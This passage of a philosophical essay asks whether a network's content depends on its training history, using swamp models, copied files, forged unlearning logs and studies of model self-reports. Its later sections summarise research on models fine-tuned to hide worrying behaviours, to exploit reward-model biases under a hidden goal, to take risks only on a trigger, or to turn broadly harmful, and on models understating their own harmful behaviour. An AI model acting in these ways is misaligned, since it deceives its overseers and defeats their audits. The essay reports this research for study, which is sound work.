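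The same reasoning applies to whether a model tracks what is true or what its raters believe. If the raters were right about every question in the preference data, training favoured neither. If they shared a misconception, the data favoured what they believed over what was true. This is the sound part of Cojocariu's criticism. Developers could counter this by including questions that most people get wrong and having specialists check the answers. That would exclude the content *most people believe this* but not *specialists believe this*. Each further set of examples can exclude only the rival contents that differ from the truth on those examples.

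For Othello-GPT, the data do separate two candidate contents. The network might represent a disc as belonging to the player about to move, or only as having the colour whose turn it would be if the players strictly alternated. These descriptions agree until a player passes. *How High Is 0.6?* found that Othello-GPT still predicted a legal move 98.67 per cent of the time after a pass, although the list of moves doesn't mark passes. If the network had followed strict alternation, it would have predicted moves for the player who had no legal ones, so the first description fits better.

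It is harder to tell whether a model's states represent the exact board position or only the group of positions that allow the same next moves. Two positions can allow the same moves if, for example, they differ only in a disc that no available move involves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) took a model that had learned to predict moves from a million games and trained it further to report the whole board. The model often recovered only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves, so its states might represent only which group the current position belongs to.

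Predicting the next move can't distinguish representing the full board from representing only the group, because both give the same prediction. Later moves can, because a disc that makes no difference now may affect which moves are legal four moves later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined how next and later tokens influence training by splitting the training gradient into parts. The direct part strengthens whatever helps to predict the next token, and it produced the bias towards groups of positions. Two other influences, pre-caching and circuit sharing, helped the network to represent the full board. Pre-caching favours computing something now because it will help with later tokens. Circuit sharing arises because the network uses the same weights at every point in a game, so a circuit that is useful at one point also runs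 at others where it isn't needed.

This kind of analysis comes closer to what a historical theory needs than probes and edits do, because it concerns why the weights changed. To determine content from a training history, we need to know which alternatives the examples distinguished and how each state affected the loss when those alternatives differed. The final weights don't contain this information, and a record of the weight changes would be little use without the examples that caused them.

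Coelho Mollo and Millière treat theories of content as scientific theories meant to explain behaviour, so they regard traditional worries about exactly which content a state has as misguided. This is reasonable when the candidate contents explain the same behaviour equally well. But a model that follows the truth and a model that follows raters' beliefs will make different mistakes, so an explanation of their behaviour has to distinguish them.

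In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be partly or fully "alien", in that they need not match human concepts, even though people wrote its training data. A modest example would be a group of Othello positions that allow the same moves, since players have no word for it. Researchers could easily miss such contents, because a probe can find only the categories they train it to look for. The first linear probes of Othello-GPT missed its encoding of the board in this way.

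## Identical weights with different histories

Two networks could have identical weights but different training histories. No one could distinguish them by probing or editing them, but on a historical theory they might still differ in content.

### Two models that match by coincidence

In the June 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two pairs of matching language models. In the case they call Swamp LLM, a model M1 goes through the usual pre-training and post-training. Another model, M2, gets no training, but its random starting weights happen to be exactly the weights M1 ended up with. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that M1's states can be about the world but M2's can't.

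They give two reasons, one for each of their two conditions for content. (The version published in February 2026 keeps both conditions.) First, M2 has no causal history, so when it is created its states carry no information about the world. Second, nothing has selected or trained M2, so its states have no functions, and nothing determines which of its outputs count as successes. They add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give M2's states functions, much as Shea thinks a little learning would for Swampman's.

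The point about information holds only until somebody uses M2. Suppose its owner looks out at the rain and types "It's pouring, should I cycle to work?" The prompt puts M2 into a state it wouldn't have entered if the owner had seen sunshine and typed something else. That state carries information about the weather, just as M1's would after the same prompt. From then on, the verdict depends entirely on M2's lack of functions.

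In the other case, Lucky Pre-Training, which an anonymous referee suggested, M1 again goes through both stages. M2 goes through only pre-training but, by coincidence, finishes with M1's final weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the verdict depends on whether pre-training can give a state the function of tracking something in the world. They argue that it can, though more tentatively than they argue from post-training. If it can, M2's states have whatever content pre-training gave them. But states that get their content from preference tuning in M1 have no content in M2, even though the two models have identical weights.

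Some states could therefore have the same content in both files, while others differ. Suppose both models give Lagos as the capital of Nigeria, which it was until 1991, because many older texts do. If preference tuning gave the relevant state in M1 the function of tracking seats of government, that state misrepresents Nigeria. The matching state in M2 is not in error if pre-training gave it only the function of tracking which city writers name.

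Missing a stage of training doesn't guarantee this difference. Something in M2's pre-training text must have pushed the state's weights to their present values. If tracking seats of government helped M2 predict that text, and if the argument from pre-training extends beyond board games, the state could have acquired the same content during pre-training.

### Copying a file

A swamp model, whose weights match a trained network's by coincidence, won't occur in practice, but people copy model files every day without training the copies. If training gives a network's states their content, we might wonder whether a copy, like a swamp model, starts with none.

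On a selected-effect theory, a copy of a trained network has content even though the copy itself was never trained. A chick's wings have the function of flying before the chick has flown, because flying helps to explain why birds have wings and pass them on. In the small network that learned to respond to a light, the weight *c* reached about 0.88 because the state C indicated the light. Similarly, if an engineer copies the file, *c* is 0.88 in the copy because it was 0.88 in the original, so what C indicated during training explains the copy's weight too. Lalor holds that structures with content must persist for a causal reason that gives them a function, and could accept the copy on the same grounds.

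The inheritance is easier to see in a faulty copy. Suppose a copying error turns *c* into −0.88, so that when the light comes on, the copy outputs −0.88 instead of the 1 that training would have required. A historical theorist can say that the copy has gone wrong, because it descends from a network trained to output 1. A randomly generated network with the same *c* would have no earlier standard to depart from.

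Someone who follows Dretske strictly might object that the copy never learned anything, and that the content of a learned state should come from the individual's own past. That is hard to accept for anyone who thinks chatbots have states with content. Developers usually train a model across many machines, save the weights to files and load them onto other machines, where many copies answer users at once, so few users interact with the hardware that did the training. If copying removed functions, hardly any model in use would have them.

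Cappelen and Dever distinguish an AI system as an abstract mathematical structure, which has no location and never began to exist, from the chips and wires that implement it. All copies of a network share one abstract structure, but a historical theorist can't give content to that structure, because it has no training history and a swamp model implements it too. The content has to belong to the physical implementations, and a copy has to get it from its line of descent.

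Researchers can investigate a model's descent by examining its weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a statistical test that starts by assuming two models' weights are independent. That assumption would be false if, for example, one model were a fine-tuned version of the other or both descended from a common ancestor. The test treats only the starting weights as random, so two models with different random starts count as independent even if both were trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

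A theorist of content would group some of these models differently. A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs is independent of the teacher for the purposes of the test, but the teacher is part of the origin of the student's data. On a chain theory of reference, the student's names could trace back through the teacher to the people who wrote the teacher's training text. Conversely, a swamp model's weights are independent of the trained model's, but any test that relies on similarity would indicate a common origin.

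### The same weight from different examples

Training on different data can also produce the same weights, and one step of gradient descent is enough to show this. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, which starts at 0, and predicts *wx* for an input *x*. If the right answer is *y*, the loss is half the squared error, ½(*wx* − *y*)², and the gradient is (*wx* − *y*) × *x*.

One engineer trains this network on an input of 1 with a right answer of 2, using a learning rate of 1. The gradient is (0 − 2) × 1 = −2, so the new weight is 0 − 1 × (−2) = 2. Another engineer starts with the same network but uses an input of 2 with a right answer of 4, and a learning rate of 0.25. The gradient is (0 − 4) × 2 = −8, so the new weight is 0 − 0.25 × (−8) = 2. Both networks now have the same weight, although the engineers trained them on different examples.

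A historical theorist needn't say that these networks differ in content. Both learned to double their input, and each gives the right answer to the other's training example. If both examples recorded the same sort of thing, such as the price of one ticket and the price of two, the histories give no reason to assign different contents.

A third engineer can reach the same weight with an example that conflicts with the others. She uses an input of 2 with a right answer of 1, and a learning rate of 1. The gradient is (0 − 1) × 2 = −2, so the new weight is again 2. Given an input of 2, her network now predicts 4 instead of 1, and the loss has risen from 0.5 to 4.5. Her network is wrong by the standard of its training, even though the second engineer's network gives the same output for the same input and is right by the standard of its own training.

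The weight in the third engineer's network has never led to a correct answer, so a theorist who thinks functions come from past success can deny that it has a function. The weights also stop matching if the first and third engineers each take another step with their own example. The first network's weight stays at 2 because its error is zero. In the third network the gradient is (4 − 1) × 2 = 6, so the weight falls to −4. The example still shows that training with different standards of correctness can produce the same weight, even with the same gradient and learning rate.

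### Forged training records

Researchers study the same effect in larger networks because of privacy law. A person may have the right to make a company delete her data, and a model trained on the data may have to "unlearn" it. The reliable method is to retrain the model without her data, which is expensive. A dishonest company could keep the old model and produce a false training record that replaces her examples with others, which is called forging.

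*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) defines forging in terms of a training log, which lists the weights after each step and the batch of examples used to compute them. An inspector checks a step by starting from the logged weights, recalculating the update and measuring how far the result is from the next logged weights. A forger leaves the weights unchanged and replaces the batches that contain the unwanted example. The forgery succeeds if every step stays within the inspector's tolerance.

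Thudi and colleagues prove that two datasets can forge each other without error if and only if they can produce the same sequences of weights from the same starting weights. Their main result is that, for any error tolerance above zero, almost every dataset belongs to a larger finite one that a forger could imitate using entirely different examples. The forger must be free to choose the batch size and draw as many new examples as needed.

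Large batches help because gradient descent uses the average gradient of each batch, and averages over many examples tend to be alike. Suppose the gradients of single examples vary around their overall average with a total variance of 1. The chance that the average of a batch of *b* examples is at least *ε* away from the overall average is then at most 1 / (*b* × *ε*²). With 1,000 examples and an *ε* of 0.1, that chance is at most 1 in 10. Two such batches therefore have at least an 81 per cent chance of both having averages within 0.1 of the overall average, and so within 0.2 of each other.

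Thudi and colleagues tested this on LeNet5, a small image-recognition network, using a collection of handwritten digits. They chose training steps that had used a particular image, drew many batches without it, and kept the batch that produced weights closest to the originals. The distance was below 10^-4, and about 10^-6 with large batches. It stayed below 10^-4 even when they drew the replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the collection.

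These are near matches, and each covers a single step. The forger starts every step from the original weights, so small errors don't build up in the log. Someone who actually trained a network on the replacement batches would start each step from slightly altered weights. Thudi and colleagues say that arbitrarily similar weights become identical once a computer stores them with finite precision. Rounding does remove many tiny differences, but two nearly equal numbers can also round in opposite directions, so that training continues from weights that are further apart.

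Later researchers have questioned how well forging works in practice. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) reports that Baluta and colleagues found exact forging unrealistic under the finite-precision arithmetic that computers use, because training can amplify even small rounding errors. It also reports that Suliman and colleagues found that forged batches can be detected, because they typically cause larger errors than the harmless randomness of ordinary training.

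Dixit and colleagues also calculate how rare suitable replacements are. In the network with one weight, the gradient at the start is −*xy*, so an example produces the same step as an input of 1 and an answer of 2 exactly when *xy* = 2. These examples form a curve, which has no area. If we allow the gradient to be off by up to *ε*, the curve widens into a thin band whose area, within any fixed region, is roughly proportional to *ε*. For linear regression and one-layer networks, Dixit and colleagues prove that the volume of suitable data also shrinks in proportion to *ε*, and eventually as fast as *ε*^*d*, where *d* is the number of values in each example.

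Their more general limit is proportional to *ε*^((*d* − *r*)/2). Here *d* is the number of dimensions of an example, which is 784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and *r* is roughly the number of directions in which the example can change with almost no effect on the gradient. If *r* were as high as 700 and *ε* were 0.01, the limit would be about 10^-84, ignoring constant factors. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger would need unusual data, which statistical tests could in principle detect.

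How easily a network can be forged depends heavily on the tolerance, so this need not conflict with the ease of forging the digit network. The learning rate in those experiments was 0.01, so a distance of 10^-6 between the weights means the gradients differed by about 10^-4. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a difference an inspector should accept, and researchers still dispute whether forgery can escape a determined inspector. None of this work produced a second practical network with exactly the same stored weights after training from start to finish on different data.

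The question about content requires only that two networks with different histories could have identical weights, and the one-weight networks show that this is possible. The digit experiments also changed the training data very little, because the replacements were other handwritten digits from the same collection. A theorist who thinks that training on digits gives a state the function of indicating sevens has no reason to change her mind if the sevens are replaced with other sevens. Theorists could dispute the content if the two sets of examples ruled out different candidate contents or recorded different things.

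Thudi and colleagues conclude that whether a model has unlearned something depends on the process that produced it, not on its weights. This does not by itself support historical externalism, because having learned from a particular photograph is a rooted property, one that depends on the past, like having met a particular person. People who disagree about whether content is also rooted can all accept that the weights don't determine whether a model learned from the photograph.

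### The same numbers from different things

Two networks can easily end up with exactly the same weights if they train on the same numbers. Suppose a tram company records that a ticket for one zone costs £2, and a weather station records that 2 millimetres of rain fell in an hour. Each trains a one-weight network with an input of 1, a correct output of 2 and a learning rate of 1. Both weights become 2 by the same calculation. Like the two harbour networks, these networks share an update history but differ in data origin.

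Given an input of 3, both networks predict 6. Suppose the company discounts a three-zone ticket to £5, and three hours of rain do leave 6 millimetres. If one network is about fares and the other about rainfall, the same output is wrong in the tram office and correct at the weather station.

The same thing could happen to a language model. Suppose the people of Earth and Twin Earth had, by 1750, written the same books, letter for letter, about their different liquids. If one model trained on Earth's books and another on Twin Earth's, from the same starting weights, they would end up identical. On Mandelkern and Linzen's approach, if the models' words refer at all, "water" refers to H2O in the Earth model's output and to XYZ in the Twin Earth model's.

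Whether the networks' internal states also differ depends on whether the origin of the data helps determine a state's function. One reason to think it does is that the fare explains the weight. If the fare had been £3, the company would have recorded a 3 and the weight would have become 3, while a change in the rainfall abroad would not have affected it.

But the weight would also have become 3 if the fare had been £2 and a clerk had typed a 3 by mistake, because the training program responds to the record, whatever the passenger paid. As long as the records are right, nothing in training favours tracking the fare over tracking the record, just as training couldn't separate two inputs that always agreed.

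Clerical errors might help to show whether the network has the function of predicting fares or records. Suppose the fare for one zone is £2, but the company has two mistaken records of it, one giving £1.80 and the other £2.20. With a small learning rate, training on both brings the weight close to 2, which matches the fare but neither record. That is some reason to say that the function is to predict fares, since the errors in the records have cancelled out. An opponent can answer that 2 is also the average of the records. So the origin of the data can help to explain a weight without yet settling its content.

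Suppose next that someone moves the tram company's network to the weather station and starts giving it hours of rain as input. A historical theorist who counts data origin will treat it like the traveller who woke up on Twin Earth. On this view, its states are still about fares until further training changes their function. An ahistorical externalist can say that they are now about rain, because the network's inputs now depend on rain. An internalist will say that the states have the same content as before and were never about fares or rain.

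### Verdicts on the cases

The table compares each network with a normally trained model that has the same weights. The last two rows instead compare the two networks in the example with each other.

| Case | Function from selection or learning | Chain of speakers, for words only | Present facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| File copy | Same: the original's training explains the copy's weights | Same: copying preserves the link to the people who wrote the training text | Same, if the copy is in similar surroundings: it has the same organisation |
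| Swamp model | Different: nothing has given its states functions | Different: no speaker's usage shaped its words, though it can pick up names from a prompt | Same, if in similar surroundings: an accidental origin is a past fact |
| Lucky Pre-Training | Partly different: it may lack functions that came from post-training | Largely the same: both models learned most of their words from people's text | Same, if in similar surroundings: the route to the weights doesn't matter |
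| Same weight from different examples | Same if the examples support the same standard, otherwise possibly different | Same if the symbols in both sets of data go back to the same things | Same, if in similar surroundings: both networks now double their input |
| Same numbers from fares and rainfall | Different if data origin counts, the same if only update history does | Different: people used the same numerals to record different things | Same for an internalist; for an externalist, different while one receives fares and the other rainfall |

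Historical theorists can thus disagree about the last row as much as they disagree with their opponents.

### Whether the fare network can be wrong

The case for a difference is most persuasive when present surroundings can't help. Suppose the tram company and the weather station have both closed, and a museum keeps the two networks on one shelf. A visitor who knows nothing about either gives each an input of 3, and each returns 6. A historical theorist can argue as follows:

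1. A prediction of 6 is wrong about the old fares and right about the old rainfall.
2. Each network's output has a content of its own, about fares in one case and rainfall in the other, so one output is inaccurate and the other accurate.
3. The networks have the same weights, input, output and surroundings.
4. Only their pasts can therefore explain why one output is inaccurate and the other isn't.

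The argument doesn't need an improbable coincidence, and both networks succeeded on their training examples, so it avoids the difficulty with the third engineer's network. But an opponent can reject the second step by saying that, until somebody uses the networks to predict something, both represent only that one number is double another, or represent nothing.

The opposing argument uses the same method as the story of the two laboratories that studied Davidson and Swampman. *What really lives in the swamp?* also illustrates this method with a universe without conscious beings, where a physics laboratory pops into existence and a standard quantum experiment begins. The usual explanations would work just as well there, so they don't depend on consciousness, even though they mention observers.

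We can treat the museum's networks in the same way. An engineer who knows that the weight doubles the input can predict what will happen if she changes the weight to 5, without knowing whether fares or rainfall produced it. This point concerns which facts an explanation has to include, so it goes beyond the claim that the past is causally idle. If researchers attribute content to internal states to give explanations like hers, and those explanations work equally well for every copy, then the copies don't differ in content.

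In their post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for networks should identify which internal states have content, help to predict the effects of intervening on them, distinguish content from mere correlation, and explain how misrepresentation is possible. The engineer can predict the effects of her edits without any history, but nothing she knows about the weight settles whether 6 was a mistake.

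The two arguments therefore differ on whether a network that nobody is using can be wrong. If it can, the standard of correctness for the museum's networks must come from something other than their present state and surroundings. If it can't, there is no mistake for their histories to explain, and an output of 6 is wrong only for someone who wants to know a fare. It would be much harder to deny that people can be wrong in such a case, since a castaway whom nobody consults can still mistake a cloud for a sail.

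## What models can report about their own training

The museum's two networks have the same weights, so if they could answer questions, both would give the same answer about whether they had learned from fares or from rainfall. But real models with different training histories seldom have identical weights, and training usually leaves signs of what it involved. A model might describe its training correctly because the training text contained the facts, because it can describe behaviour it learned, or because it can use some other trace in its weights or activations.

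A model may describe its behaviour correctly without describing its training. Suppose developers train a model on computer code full of security flaws, and it later produces the sentence "I write insecure code". This sentence describes a present disposition, so it would also be true of a swamp model with the same weights. "My developers trained me on insecure code" would be false of the swamp model, because it describes how the disposition arose.

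### What the training text supplies

Developers can tell a model who made it, either through examples in post-training or through instructions they place before each conversation. If the model then names the right company, those examples or instructions are enough to explain its answer, without any other link to its past. Its mistakes about who made it show how much it depends on such text.

*Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, including a Mistral model. These counts add up to more than 11 because some models made different claims in different tests. In *STEMMA* (2026), which tests whether models identify themselves consistently, most of the wrong answers were Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Neither result measures how often models make this mistake in ordinary use, because *STEMMA*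 uses adversarial prompts and *Just Ask* collected its answers while trying to extract models' hidden instructions.

*Just Ask* suggests that material from the best-known companies dominates fine-tuning data. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) had already linked some mistaken claims about a model's identity to mentions of popular services in general training text. Suppose another developer fine-tunes a model on ChatGPT's answers, and the model outputs "OpenAI made me." The statement is false, but it is weak evidence of where the data came from. It is weak because ordinary web pages about ChatGPT could cause the same mistake.

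*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traces models' statements about themselves, including denials that they are conscious, to their training data. It counts such statements in two pre-training collections and two sets of post-training data, and follows the resulting behaviour through 66 saved versions of the weights from pre-training and three stages of post-training. When researchers gave the finished models the same task without the usual chat format, most of the trained self-description disappeared. A model's training history is the same in either format, so this self-description seems to belong to the assistant character that the chat format elicits. The paper argues that if developers have trained a model to deny being conscious, its denial is not evidence for or against its being conscious.

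Training text also describes how AI systems generally behave, and a model can repeat that description as if it were describing itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with nine behavioural evaluations. One measured how often a model gives up a correct answer to a question in various academic subjects when a user objects. They asked twelve models (counting three of them twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning) to predict their own rates, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean the predictions were useless.

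When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. When Blandfort and Pawar asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the answers predicted each model's behaviour about equally well, at 0.28. The average of the other models' self-predictions was a better predictor, at 0.35. The most advanced models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that the models understated their harmful behaviour.

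These results show that a model can lack even the more modest kind of self-knowledge, which concerns its present dispositions. Blandfort and Pawar suggest nothing in pre-training or preference training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

### Describing behaviour learned from examples

Models do much better when researchers give them one strong new tendency and ask about it directly. The best-known experiments come from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Betley and colleagues. According to *Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of a tendency, such as choosing risky options, without ever describing it in the training data, then asked about it in a new conversation that contained no examples. In a typical answer quoted in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model asked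 to describe its predisposition in choosing between lotteries answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure.

The model produces these answers itself, without an extra tool to read them out. But Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that very little has to change inside a model for it to produce them. They repeated three of Betley's set-ups on open models using adapters, which leave the original weights alone and add a small trainable correction. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but the smallest kind of adapter for it has only 2,000 numbers to train. They also tried a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the activations at one layer.

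The table gives the percentage of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour. In the game, the model has to get a person to say a secret word without using it.

| Trained behaviour | Model | Adapters in every layer | Smallest adapter, one layer | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky options | Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 82 | 85 | 87 |
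| Game with the word "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 66 | 66 |
| Game with the word "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 68 | 56 | 61 |

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had already found the same thing for risky choices in Gemma 3 12B. They propose that the model had a representation of risk before fine-tuning, and that this representation affects both its choices and its self-descriptions. On this explanation, fine-tuning on risky choices pushes the activations towards risk, which changes both, and the model needs no record of the training examples to describe itself correctly.

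A model's choices and its descriptions of them do not automatically match. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the directions in activation space that change risk-taking differ from those that change self-reported risk. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model learned this almost perfectly but did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had such a trigger. Betley's team had obtained better results on this task.

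Researchers disagree about how to interpret the successes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* holds that they require privileged access to the model's own internals. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious and allow that training a model to take risks may simply train it to call itself risk-seeking as well. Either way, the answers describe only what the model is now disposed to do. One question from Bozoukov and colleagues even supplies the history. It begins "We have fine-tuned you" and asks only which way the model now leans. The steered risk model did as well as the fine-tuned one, although nobody had changed its weights.

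### Finer reports and changed behaviour

A model trained to take risks can describe the change in one word. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something more detailed that they couldn't guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one type of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between flats. For each character, a program randomly drew five importance scores between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the options. If Macbeth's score for ceiling height is −60, he leans towards low ceilings. The program then multiplied each feature's value by its score and added up the results to calculate which of two options the character would choose.

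Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them any scores. They then inferred from new choices which scores the models were effectively using, and asked the models in separate conversations to state the scores. The stated scores had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the inferred scores. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what buyers like can't explain the result. When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75.

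This is good evidence that models can report quantitative facts about how they make decisions when they play these characters. But Macbeth's preference for low ceilings could have come from 50 choices, from 5,000 or from a programmer, and nobody asked the models where it came from.

If a model's self-reports were about its past, they should still show some sign of a tendency that later training removed. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in many unrelated situations. They then fine-tuned the harmful models on correct answers or secure code, which on average undid a little under half of the increase in harmfulness. At each stage they asked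 the models to rate themselves on scales such as good to evil and honest to dishonest.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rating for bad traits rose from 0.04 to 0.53 and then fell to 0.19. Across the 15 versions, it correlated with measured harmfulness at 0.79. The self-ratings therefore followed the models' present state fairly well, although all the repaired models had a harmful stage in their past. The match was poorer after the repair. Models that had trained on trivia still scored 0.43 for harmfulness but rated themselves at 0.14. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten responses to each prompt. Vaugrante and colleagues asked only about present traits, so their experiment doesn't show whether a repaired model could have reported its earlier stage.

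Training can also make a model's self-description out of date. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own measured behaviour. The models became better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the fine-tuning also changed the behaviour they were predicting. Suppose a model learns from its record that it gives in to 30 per cent of objections, and this training reduces the rate to 10 per cent. If it still answers "30 per cent", it correctly describes its behaviour before the fine-tuning but is wrong about its current behaviour.

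An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2024), reached a more favourable conclusion about self-prediction. It found that models trained to predict their own responses did so better than other models trained on the same data, and that they adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed. The results may differ because *Looking Inward* asked about a response to a single prompt, which a model can partly work out while it reads the prompt, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many prompts. They suggest that no single run of the network represents such a rate. Both kinds of prediction concern dispositions, and neither requires access to how the model acquired them.

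### Training order in the activations

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, come closest to showing that a model can report something about its training history. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, such as when they were born and what they did, and replaced the names with made-up ones so that the model couldn't rely on what it had already learned about them. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on one group after another. Then they recorded the model's activations as it read new questions about the made-up names.

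When the researchers averaged the activations for each group and plotted the averages along a suitable direction, the six groups appeared in the order of training. A probe distinguished names in the first group from names in the last with more than 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers tested the probe on names it had not been trained on, so it had not just memorised each name's group. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent when they mixed all the groups together from the start, used a model without the fine-tuning or shuffled the probe's labels. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence explained only a little of the effect.

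The trace that the probe detects seems to combine how recently and how much the model trained on something, so it isn't exactly a date. When the researchers trained the model on an old group again, that group moved to the recent end of the line. Training on one group for 15 rounds instead of 5 also moved it in the recent direction. After 30 further rounds with all the groups mixed together, a probe could still separate the first group from the last with about 63 per cent accuracy, although the model had by then trained on both equally recently.

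The probe isn't part of the model, so its success doesn't show that the model can use the trace. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had trained on two groups in turn to answer the question "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. It answered correctly for 79.8 per cent of the names left out of this fine-tuning. The model can therefore use the trace to answer a question about its own training, and the answer isn't just a description of its behaviour. But it needed thousands of labelled examples to learn which activations go with which stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether a model could do this without such training, and they don't claim that models ordinarily use the trace.

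A similar experiment gives a reason for caution about what the extra training taught. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) studied quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, usually after training. They asked four models with 8 to 32 billion weights whether they had been quantized and how many bits their weights had. The models' answers didn't reliably track the truth, even when the models could see text they had written. Yet probes that classified the weights as 16, 8 or 4 bits were almost always right from the first quantized layer through the middle layers, and more than 80 per cent accurate in the last third.

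Izawa and colleagues then trained an adapter to connect the activations with the right answer. The models became perfect at reporting the number of bits, but only for the quantization method in the training examples. 8-bit models made by other methods always reported 16 bits. The models had learned to label particular patterns in their activations, not to recognise quantization in general. Training order may be different, since the direction Krasheninnikov and colleagues found was roughly the same in separate runs with different data. However, they tested the model's own reports only on names from the two groups it had already learned.

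Similarly, when a model gives a wrong answer about the world, it may have learned a fact that has since gone out of date, or it may have made the answer up. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to separate the two. Given one of each, the probe would correctly tell which was which between 89 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The answers themselves looked alike, so an investigator using the probe could detect a difference that a reader would not see.

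### Helping a model to confess

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this limitation. They fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have known habits, such as playing down fire risks. Then they trained a single adapter that they could attach to any of these versions to make it describe its own habit.

The adapter also worked on models with quite different habits, including 56 from an existing benchmark that had each learned to hide a worrying behaviour. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. Models may also need this help for reasons other than deliberate concealment. In tests with the Qwen3 family, models without the adapter described their habits less than 10 per cent of the time, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.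 The contrast with Betley's results is probably due in part to the wording of the questions. Shenoy and colleagues asked general questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics, while questions like "risk or safety?" already name the relevant trait.

The reports the adapter produced were also mostly about dispositions. Some of the test models had learned to answer harmful requests in a cipher. With the adapter, most of them reported at least once that they would comply with harmful requests, but they didn't mention the cipher. Another model had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without, but it never reported the hidden goal its training had given it, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

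One result suggests some sensitivity to history. The model reported a behaviour 22 to 26 per cent of the time if it acquired the behaviour after Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter, but only 8 to 10 per cent of the time if it already had the behaviour when they trained the adapter. The adapter may partly respond to whatever has changed since its training. But the comparison with an earlier version comes from the investigator's procedure, and the model's answers don't include when the change happened.

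### What outsiders can recover

An investigator with the right records can learn much more about a model's history than by asking the model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, imagine that Alice trains a language model and suspects Bob of using a version of it. Alice has a record of the order of her training examples. Models tend to retain recent examples better, so if Bob's model descends from hers, it should give slightly higher probabilities to the examples that came late in her training. Because Alice shuffled her examples at random, an unrelated model should not show this pattern, even if it was trained on the same texts.

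The pattern is faint, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one in 100 million chance of matching the training order so well. They also found that one widely used Pythia model was almost certainly trained on a different version of its dataset from the documented one.

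Alice sometimes needs only a few hundred tokens of Bob's text if she repeats the last part of her training several times, with the examples in a different order each time, and checks which version fits his text best. The tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, by contrast, require both models' weights. In all these cases the investigator makes the comparison. Alice's tests could all link Bob's model to hers, and the model could still produce text saying that OpenAI made it.

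Other tools work from a single model's weights. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains a separate network on many small language models with known training histories. Given a new model's weights, this network estimates the mixture of texts the model was trained on, detects any fine-tuning and identifies the weights it changed. Its mixture estimates had 25 per cent less error than those of earlier methods.

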